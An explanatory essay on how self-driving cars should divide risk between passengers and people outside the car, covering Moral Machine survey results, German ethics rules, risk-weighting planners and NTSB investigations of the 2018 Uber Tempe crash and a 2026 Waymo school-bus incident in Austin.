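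### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine, the online survey behind Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, used similar questions on a far larger scale. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 crashes and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The crashes differed in nine ways, including the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were inside the car or in front of it. Because several of these changed at once, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected whom visitors spared.

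Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

Countries fell into three broad groups. Visitors from an Eastern group, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Those from a Southern group, mostly Latin America along with France and some territories with French ties, had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. But the slight preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three groups, so we can learn little about passenger priority from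 regional differences.

The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues point out that people in countries culturally close to the United States gave answers similar to those of Americans. This similarity supports the comparisons between countries more than the overall figures, because it would not reveal a bias that visitors everywhere shared.

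Visitors also could not say that a difference shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how companies should program cars. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When others were also given the option of treating both groups equally, 97.9% took it.

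Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of the answers, because the first two mentioned killing while the third mentioned only equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray used less flattering words in a second study, support for equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The reply also reported on 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who set sliders to show how much each difference should matter, with equality in the middle. They still favoured the young, the larger group and people who crossed legally, but most often chose equality on social status. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced some people's final settings.

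The two teams' results agree about passengers and pedestrians. In both sets of data, the most common answer was to treat them equally.

### Equal treatment does not steer the car

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a choice. A car that ignores who people are may still have to hit one of them, so it also needs a rule that tells it what to do. They gave 102 people dilemmas about a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. People picked the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating between victims. Age was the exception, as most answers favoured saving the child.

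None of these dilemmas involved a passenger, and staying on course has odd results when a passenger is involved. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a boulder falls in front of a car. The car can hit the boulder and kill its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The table compares this case with Millar's tunnel problem, assuming one passenger and one person outside the car.

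| Rule | Child ahead, wall to the side | Boulder ahead, pedestrian on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | The child dies | The pedestrian dies |
| Protect people outside | The passenger dies | The passenger dies |
| Stay on course | The child dies | The passenger dies |
| Choose at random | Either may die | Either may die |
| Save the most lives | No answer | No answer |

Staying on course therefore saves the passenger in one case and kills them in the other, although the rule does not depend on who is in the car.

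### The case for the passenger

Milford and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz drew considerable public criticism when it announced in 2016 that its self-driving cars would put their occupants first. They interviewed 46 people who develop or regulate self-driving cars or work in related fields, mostly in Western countries. They asked what the car should do, then varied the details to see what would change the experts' minds. Only three insisted on protecting the occupant whatever the details. One of them expected manufacturers to do so anyway.

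The moral version of the commercial argument is that a company that sells someone a ride owes that person care that it doesn't owe a stranger. A taxi driver should wait for a passenger to fasten a seat belt, for example. But this duty covers what the driver may do with their own time and effort, and doesn't allow them to mount the pavement and run someone over to save the passenger. A contract between a company and its customer can't give either of them a right to impose that harm on somebody else.

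The duty has more force in the case of the wall, because there the passenger dies only if the company's own software steers into it. Many people would hesitate to get into a car that might do that on purpose. But if the car continues, it runs over the child and kills them, so the company can't describe continuing as merely failing to help. The philosopher Philippa Foot, whose work started the debate now known as the trolley problem, discussed a trolley driver who must hit five people on one track or one on another. Hölzer (2025) explains in *Enter Technico* that Foot thought the driver has a duty not to kill anyone on either track, and may therefore choose the lesser harm. By that reasoning, the car may kill its passenger to save ten people, but when there is one life on each side, there is no lesser harm to choose.

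Another argument for favouring passengers is that their presence can be certain, while it may be uncertain whether the shape in the road is a child, or whether the child will jump clear. Perhaps the car should save the person it is certain to be able to save.

Uncertainty is a good reason to give a possible harm less weight, but it may not help the passenger much. Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that a shape ahead is a child, who would have a 40% chance of dying if hit, and a 5% chance that its belted passenger would die if it swerved into a wall. Continuing then carries a 20% risk of a death and swerving only 5%, so the car should swerve despite the uncertainty. If the passenger's risk were 30%, it should continue. In both cases the car gives equal weight to the child's and the passenger's risk of death, so it isn't favouring its passenger.

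### The case for people outside

Eight of the experts refused to let the car mount the pavement to avoid a boulder, however much the interviewers changed the details. They argued that the occupant, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling by car.

The argument from consent is weaker than these experts thought. Passengers accept the ordinary risks of a journey, but that does not mean they agree that the car may kill them to save somebody else. Some passengers, such as children, do not consent at all. One expert maintained that children in a self-driving vehicle must bear its dangers because their parents chose it, but a parent's choice is a poor reason to count a child's life for less. Pedestrians also know that cars use the roads they cross, so if knowing the risk amounted to consent, they would have consented too.

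A better argument against favouring passengers is that the danger comes from a heavy, fast-moving vehicle, and its passengers benefit from the journey. People on foot create very little danger, so it seems fairer for the passengers to bear the harm. A taxi passenger contributes less to the danger than the company that runs the taxi, but the crash can injure only the passenger or the pedestrian.

This argument is strongest for someone on the pavement. It is weaker for an adult who runs across a motorway, since that person helped to create the emergency. Several experts gave weight to who had broken the rules, though one rejected the idea of jaywalking because it takes public space away from people. A child who trips into the road has only technically broken a rule.

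There is a good case against steering at a bystander to save the passenger. It is much less clear whether the car must kill its passenger to spare one person already in its path, and neither the duty to customers nor the danger that cars create settles that question.

### What the German rules settle

Germany was the first country to give official guidance on such crashes. Its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's rules require cars to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. They prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. That conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young among Moral Machine participants,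 and Awad and colleagues predict a backlash when a car first sacrifices children.

The commission also said that genuine choices between one life and another can't be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The commission thought it would be hard to turn such a judgement, made in hindsight about one emergency, into instructions written in advance.

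The commission tried to separate two situations in deciding whether the number of people harmed should matter. Before a crash, nobody knows who the victim will be, so software that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, as vaccination is. Programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may therefore be justifiable. In an actual emergency, however, the car must not sacrifice one person to save others. The members couldn't agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger.

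Two of the commission's statements about passengers are hard to reconcile. It says that nobody can impose on a car's user a duty to die for others, and that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. With the boulder ahead, both statements can hold, because the car does not sacrifice its passenger by staying off the pavement. With the child ahead and the wall to the side, they seem to conflict. One way to reconcile them is to say that a car "sacrifices" someone only if it turns towards a person who was not already in danger. The car would then stay on course in both cases, and the child would die even though the child did not create the danger.

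A German law of 2021, which Hölzer describes using an unofficial translation, made part of this binding. The car must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, and must give human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the car may not weigh people by personal characteristics. Age and gender clearly count, but being a passenger describes where someone is sitting, so the ban, at least as translated, doesn't obviously settle whether the car may favour a passenger over a pedestrian.

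### Are such crashes too rare to matter?

Some researchers think that technology will prevent these dilemmas or that they are too rare to deserve attention. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even unlikely events will happen once millions of self-driving cars are on the road. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how often human drivers face such choices, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They argue that society needs an agreed answer however rare the cases are.

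But the rarity of these dilemmas affects which rule is safe to program. Suppose a real choice between a passenger and a group of pedestrians arises once in a billion miles, and the software wrongly detects one every 10 million miles. Cars programmed to sacrifice the passenger would then drive into a wall needlessly 100 times for each real case. The rule could kill far more people than it saves, even if it seems right when everyone's fate is certain.

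Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher, focuses on the technical side of this objection. Current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Swerving adds uncertainty, because other road users may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit something else. Hölzer concludes that the car should brake by default and not swerve.

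According to Hölzer, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, lets a car swerve only if that is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking. The swerve must also not cause a collision with another road user in its path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. Swerving onto the pavement and hitting a pedestrian would break the collision rule. Swerving into a wall would break the safety rule if the car must keep each group at least as safe as braking would. If it only has to keep the total harm as low as braking would, swerving into the wall to save ten people might be allowed.

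Braking is sensible advice because it reduces the force of a crash, makes the car easier to predict, and works even when the software has misidentified what is ahead. But it isn't neutral between passengers and people outside the car. A car meets pedestrians in its path far more often than falling boulders, so when braking is not enough, the person harmed because the car stayed in its lane will usually be outside it.

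A car that ignores personal features such as age may still treat people unequally. Sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, so the car may detect a child later than an adult. Better sensors and training data would reduce this inequality more than any rule for unavoidable crashes.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend simplified dilemmas as a way to isolate a moral issue that realistic detail would hide. That is a fair defence of using them in philosophy. The surveys also usefully showed that people tend to see passengers and pedestrians as equals, which an engineer could apply to the small risks of everyday driving. But a survey in which the deaths are certain is no guide to when a real car should swerve.

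### What a car does without a crash rule

The training data for an imitation-trained policy probably includes many drivers who brake hard in their lane and hardly any who choose between hitting a wall and hitting a child. The policy will therefore probably brake and continue in its lane. It may also behave erratically because the scene is so unlike its training data. For example, a small change in the position of the wall might produce a different movement.

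The effect of a reward is easier to work out. The collision term in Alpamayo-R1's reward is the same whether the car hits one pedestrian, ten pedestrians or a wall. If every available path hits something, that term doesn't affect the choice, and the car scores highest for a smooth path close to the human driver's. If the human driver in the training example braked in the lane, the policy learns to stay on course and hit the child in one case and the boulder in the other, although nobody decided whether it should favour its passengers.

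Small changes to the collision term can produce a very different car:

- If the reward counts the probability of a collision, a pedestrian who has a 30% chance of jumping clear costs less than a wall, which can't move. The car learns to steer towards people because they might get out of the way.
- If it measures the force on the car, hitting a pedestrian costs little and hitting a wall costs a lot. The car learns to protect its passenger.
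- If it estimates injuries to everyone, as Censi and colleagues' rule about energy transferred to human bodies tries to do, the car takes both sides into account. It may then sacrifice its passenger when that reduces the total.

An engineer might choose any of these for ordinary reasons, such as faster training or lower repair bills, but each also acts as a crash rule. A separate safety layer may override the result. For example, it could block any path that mounts the pavement, which would protect the pedestrian in the boulder case.

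A developer can find out what its car has learned by simulating both cases several hundred times, with slightly different speeds, distances and visibility, and recording whom the car hits. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted an independent body to review guidance on how companies program these vehicles. That body would learn more from these results than from a company's assurance that its software contains no rule about whom to save.

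## How should everyday driving divide risk between passengers and pedestrians?

On every trip, self-driving cars choose how fast to drive, how far to stay from the kerb and how much room to leave in front, whereas few will ever have to choose between hitting a wall and hitting a child. Each of these everyday choices makes some people slightly safer and others slightly less safe. The differences are far too small to notice on a single trip, but they help determine who gets hurt over a hundred million miles.

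### How a car moves risk between people

Suppose a car is driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving half a metre to the right lowers the risk of a collision with the lorry, which could kill the car's passenger, but raises the risk of hitting the cyclist. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a 2014 Google patent for adjusting a car's position in its lane. Under the patent, a car could protect itself by moving away from a lorry, even if that brought it closer to a small car on the other side. It could also leave more room for vulnerable road users.

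According to *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), a self-driving car that kept away from trucks would, over millions of miles, expose truck drivers to slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. Similarly, a developer might make its cars leave a longer gap behind trucks, because hitting a heavy vehicle is more dangerous for the people in the car behind. A disproportionate share of their crashes would then be with smaller, cheaper cars. A driving policy could learn this habit without anyone intending it, if its reward penalised only injuries to its own passengers.

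Driving faster adds much more risk for pedestrians than for passengers. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles an hour) hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian and the two move on together, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5, so a belted passenger may be unhurt. If the car drives faster past the parked van at the crosswalk, nearly all the extra danger falls on whoever is behind the van.

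### Where people would put the car

Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany where a self-driving car should drive between two other vehicles. Each person saw one of 29 situations and could move the car to any of 99 positions. The chance of a collision was very small. It was lowest in the middle and rose more and more steeply towards either side. Participants had to assume that a collision would kill everyone in the two vehicles involved. The researchers varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, sometimes put a cyclist on the right, and sometimes asked participants to imagine being inside the self-driving car.

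With one person in the car on each side, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one neighbouring car carried more people, they moved away from it, accepting a higher chance of a crash to lower the chance of the crash that would kill more people. On average, participants moved an empty self-driving car by about 2.2 positions out of 99 for each extra person in the fuller car. Those who imagined themselves inside moved it by about 1.6, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. With four extra people on one side, the total shift is only six to nine positions.

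These participants seem less selfish than those in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but preferred not to buy one. They also seem to have understood what they were giving up, since 92% of the 108 people in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest for the self-driving car. But the risk was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by accepting slightly more of it. Krügel and Uhl suggest a stricter test, in which participants would lose real money whenever their car crashed.

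It is also unclear how well the participants represent the public. An earlier version of the paper with the same main title, by Krügel and Uhl (2022), reports that 4,104 people started the survey and that 56% were excluded for failing at least one of two questions about the situation. Those who remained may be unusually comfortable with probabilities. In the situations with an empty car, participants who also solved a well-known bat-and-ball trick question gave more weight to the number of people at risk. The general public might therefore have moved the car less.

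Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than the driver of a car, but this difference could also have been due to chance. Every collision in the experiment was fatal to everyone involved, which removed the main reason for giving cyclists more room, that they are more likely to die in a crash.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to eight countries and almost 11,000 people. The vast majority of participants in every country weighed the severity of an accident as well as its probability, and results hardly differed between countries. The gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they want for themselves disappeared in all eight. Participants in no country protected cyclists more than the cyclists' greater vulnerability would explain.

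This is much more agreement between countries than the Moral Machine found, although similar national averages can hide disagreement within each country. The results support developers who consider the severity of harm as well as its probability, and who count people outside the car as much as passengers. Krügel (2024) explains, in a dissertation also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, why some philosophers would give such results little weight. They object that most participants have little experience of self-driving cars and may change their minds, and that surveys collect choices without the arguments for them.

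### Three rules and an example

A developer who wants to count everybody still needs a rule for comparing one person's risk with another's. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the risk to each person on the road, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Three simple rules are:

- Least total risk: choose the manoeuvre with the smallest *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ.
- Least risk to the worst-off: choose the manoeuvre with the smallest max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ).
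- Least inequality: choose the manoeuvre with the smallest sum of |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| over all pairs of people.

Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian on a narrow lane with a deep ditch on the other side. In manoeuvre A, the car keeps away from the ditch and passes close to the pedestrian. In manoeuvre B, it gives the pedestrian more room and drives nearer the ditch. The table gives each person's risk of death in chances per million.

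| | Passenger | Pedestrian | Total | Highest risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Manoeuvre B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The rule that minimizes total risk selects A, and the other two rules select B. Over a million such passes, B would kill three more passengers and one fewer pedestrian than A.

Least inequality is a poor rule by itself. It would rate a manoeuvre that gave both people a risk of 9 as highly as B, since the difference is zero in both cases. Its result also depends on who counts as part of the scene. Suppose the scene includes three people standing in a nearby field at no risk. Including the differences between them and the other two people, the differences add up to 22 for A and 24 for B, so the rule selects A, although nobody's risk has changed.

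A developer can combine the rules in a single cost:

cost = *a* × total + *b* × highest risk + *c* × difference

With all three weights at 1, the total is 15 for A and 12 for B, so the car chooses the lower total and makes room for the pedestrian. If the developer raises *a* to 3, the totals become 27 for A and 28 for B, so the car passes close. The choice changes at *a* = 2.5. If an engineer replaces the total with the average, perhaps to make scenes with different numbers of people comparable, that point moves to *a* = 5, and with *a* still at 3 the car would make room again. Like the penalty for a crash, the choice between total and average looks technical but can decide who bears the danger.

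### A planner that combines the rules

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths for the car and estimates each road user's risk on each path. Among the paths on which the risk stays below a fixed maximum, it picks the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress. If no path qualifies, it considers only risk. For example, the planner would stay behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would raise the risk above the maximum.

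To estimate harm, the planner calculates how sharply a collision would change each person's speed, as in the example of the 75 kg pedestrian. A formula fitted to American crash records converts that change into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without protection. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and gender. Their risk cost is roughly

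*w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^γ

Unlike the worst-off rule above, the last term measures how badly a collision could hurt someone, regardless of how likely the collision is. Equal weights are therefore misleading. A collision with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a harm of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a risk of only 0.0005, but the greatest harm is 0.5. The exponent γ shrinks the harm term, but γ would have to be about 11 to reduce 0.5 to 0.0005.

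The planner can also discount the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. The risk to someone who breaks a traffic rule counts for less, but it always counts, and drivers always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and fast. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they expect to stop. But a child who runs into the road hasn't considered whether the car will stop, and would still get less protection than an adult who waits for the signal. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

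They tested the planner, without the discount, in 2,000 simulated scenes from the United States, Europe and China. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because nearly all the others were close to zero:

- For the self-driving car, the risks were similar under the combined and selfish planners.
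- For all other road users together, they were significantly lower under the combined planner.
- For pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, the improvement was especially large, and it outweighed the extra risk to the car. Their risks still remained higher than the car's, because a collision injures them more severely.

The simulated crashes are weaker evidence of a benefit. Geisslinger and colleagues found that the combined and selfish planners led to about the same total harm to road users outside the car. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The other road users in the simulations also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

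The planner adds up risks only for road users it has detected, so its cost function, like Alpamayo-R1's reward, leaves out anyone who may be hidden behind a parked van. Geisslinger and colleagues did not propose final values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They think society should agree on these values.

### Risk from the other person's side

A self-driving car's planned moves may surprise the people around it. If it overtakes a slower vehicle through the driver's blind spot and then cuts in, its sensors may show a comfortable gap, but the other driver suddenly finds a car in front. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that planners such as Geisslinger and colleagues' miss this danger because they estimate every risk from the car's point of view.

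In their method, the car estimates two risks for each possible collision. The first estimate uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user's movements and the harm to its own passengers. The second uses the other person's likely uncertainty about the car's movements and the harm to that person. An egoistic planner minimises the first risk, an altruistic planner the second, and a collective planner the average of the two. The collective planner therefore follows the rule of least total risk, but with better-informed estimates. All three planners also try to keep to their route and speed.

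Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenes at junctions, at merges and on an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results because it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

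The collective planner delayed the car very little. In every type of scene, the car's average distance was within 2% of its distance under the egoistic planner, sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. At the junction, the altruistic planner covered up to 11% less. When Tolksdorf and colleagues assumed that other drivers could predict the car well, the collective planner merged into a narrow gap. When they assumed that the drivers were unsure, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

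Nobody has a good model yet of how other people predict a self-driving car's behavior, so the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. As in Geisslinger and colleagues' tests, the other road users did not react. Most of the evidence concerns vehicles, so it may not apply to pedestrians. But the idea fits crosswalks well, because a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has had no chance to see how fast the car is coming.

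### Should people outside the car get extra protection?

A planner that multiplies probability by severity already accounts for pedestrians and cyclists being easier to injure than people in cars. Extra protection means also counting a risk of death to a pedestrian as worse than an equal risk to a passenger. In the example of the lane and the ditch, a planner that minimizes total risk chooses B only if it gives the pedestrian's risk more than three times the weight of the passenger's.

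The philosopher Brian Berkey offers a reason for such a weight in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*. Berkey starts from the view that developers should reduce total harm first and otherwise distribute road risks equally, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. One such reason may be that people who travel by car benefit from a danger they create for others, a point already raised about unavoidable crashes. Berkey suggests this position without defending it in detail, and does not say how much more of the risk people who travel by car should bear.

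The argument justifies some priority for pedestrians, but a factor of three seems too high to me. A passenger in a driverless taxi may be a child, or someone who can't walk far enough to do without a car. Most adults are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, so a rule that kills three more passengers to save one pedestrian makes most of them less safe overall. A smaller weight would still settle close cases in the pedestrian's favour.

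In practice, the car can often protect the pedestrian by delaying its passenger rather than putting them at greater risk. Suppose a third manoeuvre is to slow down behind the pedestrian. This takes two more seconds, leaves the passenger's risk at 1 and reduces the pedestrian's from 5 to 2. Compared with A, a million passes would save three lives and delay passengers by a total of 23 days. Hardly anyone would think that too long. But on a wide, empty road, the same two seconds might remove a risk of only 1 in 100 billion. Saving one life would then take more than 6,000 years of waiting, and longer still if other cars were stuck behind.

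Berkey thinks developers should resist the commercial pressure to favour their customers, partly because wealthier people are likely to get self-driving cars first. If those cars protected their passengers at the expense of everyone else, wealthier people would be buying safety by putting poorer drivers in more danger. Berkey finds it troubling that large SUVs already have this effect. Driverless taxis may weaken the argument, because people who can't afford a self-driving car might still afford a ride, but the taxis don't help a pedestrian who never rides in one.

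One reply is that self-driving cars that favor their passengers would still make everybody safer if they replaced much worse human drivers. Berkey agrees that such cars would be better than human drivers, but doubts that these are the only two options, since companies could explain to customers that riding in an impartial car is much safer than driving themselves.

Berkey argues that no company may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their passengers, but that once one company does so, its competitors are probably free to follow. A single company could therefore release the whole industry from this duty, and the others' earlier restraint would no longer protect pedestrians. This is a good reason to limit such favouritism through regulation.

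A developer can also leave the car's driving as it is and ask people outside the car to adapt. *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) reports that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has asked pedestrians to be lawful and considerate around self-driving cars. Other proposals would have cyclists carry electronic devices that make them easier to detect. These devices might prevent some collisions, but Borenstein and colleagues warn that designers may come to rely on them, which would put anyone whose device was broken or left at home in more danger than before. Cyclists would also have to buy the devices themselves, even though other people's cars create the danger.

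### Can fewer injuries overall excuse more for one group?

Developers and regulators often judge self-driving cars by net risk, the change in harm after gains and losses are added together. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen think this hides too much. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) imagines a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. It also quotes the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, despite the net saving of 900 lives.

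The case for accepting Goodall's car is that 900 more people would die without it. As with Gogoll and Müller's compulsory setting, people have a self-interested reason to agree if they are equally likely to be in any position on the road. But people who walk everywhere would face more danger and get nothing in return.

It also matters whether the developer could avoid the extra deaths. If they happen because the software fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, the developer can improve the software or keep the cars out of some streets until it has. The 1,000 lives saved inside cars don't depend on leaving the fault in place. A net gain could excuse a higher risk for one group only if no practical change would remove that risk and keep most of the gain. A developer that can lower its cars' speed near pedestrians will rarely be able to show that no such change exists. Cars that made pedestrians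 10% safer and passengers 80% safer might be unfair, but the case would be different because pedestrians would still be better off than before.

Koopman and Widen want developers to minimise such transfers of risk, even if this limits the total benefit. They cite a 2020 report for the European Commission, which recommended that no category of road user face more harm than before, and that self-driving cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

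Britain's draft safety principles are less strict. Under Principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users and avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The Department for Transport explains in the same document that improving safety overall should not make any group less safe. But the word "disproportionate" seems to allow some increase, and the draft doesn't specify what the increase should be proportionate to. A developer could defend Goodall's car by arguing that 100 deaths are proportionate to 1,000 lives saved. Deleting "disproportionate" would make the principle match the explanation.

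Principle 7 requires safe interaction with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and consideration for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. It supports giving these people more room and approaching them more slowly. However, neither principle settles the choice between A, which has the lower total risk, and B, which is more considerate to the pedestrian.

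Waymo's record suggests that a developer can make several groups safer at once. The company's own research on 56.7 million driverless miles, which the Department for Transport cites, also covers cyclists and motorcyclists, up to January 2025:

| Crashes with injuries to | Waymo's cars compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% fewer |
| Cyclists | 82% fewer |
| Motorcyclists | 82% fewer |

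These figures cover at most a little over a quarter of the driverless miles Waymo had completed by August 2026. They also depend on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Koopman and Widen point out that an average driver has an older car and also drives on bad roads and in snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. As an extreme test, suppose human drivers on trips comparable to Waymo's injured only a fifth as many people per mile as the comparison assumed. The reduction would then be 60% for pedestrians and 10% for cyclists and motorcyclists. The true error is probably much smaller, and it could even be in the opposite direction, because city streets have more people on foot than most roads. On these figures, Waymo does not appear to have protected its passengers by increasing the risk to any of these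 three groups.

The figures can't show how Waymo divides risk between passengers and pedestrians, because they include no separate result for passengers. A small group, such as wheelchair users, could also face a higher risk that isn't visible in the total for pedestrians. Deaths are still too rare to compare. To apply principle 6, a regulator would need separate injury figures for passengers, children and disabled pedestrians, and it might wait years for enough crashes involving the smallest of these groups to make a comparison.

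## What can fairly be asked of the people who supervise the car?

Most of the danger that a self-driving car poses to other people depends on decisions the developer made before the trip. Companies still rely on supervisors to catch the remaining mistakes, and a supervisor who misses one is easy to blame. The supervisor's error is usually simple to describe, such as looking at a phone or giving a wrong answer, while the company's part may consist of dozens of design and staffing decisions. Federal investigators have examined both the supervisor's conduct and the company's decisions in two American cases.

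### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators reconstruct the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver:

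| Time before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not make an emergency stop | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | | Starts to steer left |
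| Impact | Travelling at 39 mph | |

The driver's phone was streaming a television show, and the driver looked up with 1 second left before the crash. At 45 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 59 metres to stop. A car travelling at that speed covers 59 metres in about 3 seconds, so the driver looked up far too late to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

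The car had several seconds' more warning than Vasquez but used it poorly. It classified Herzberg as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. Once the car could no longer avoid a crash, Uber's design did not let it brake hard just to soften the impact, and relied instead on the driver, who by then had 1.2 seconds. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system working, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

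The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of test drivers, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed what the drivers were doing, and it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The board also named Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so its list of causes is not a ranking of guilt.

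The driver faced criminal charges, but the company did not. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. None of the people who had decided to remove the second person or disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking were charged.

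### Austin, January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so other traffic had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver went past the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB published these preliminary findings in March 2026, when it had not determined a probable cause.

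Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported 19 cases to federal regulators. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

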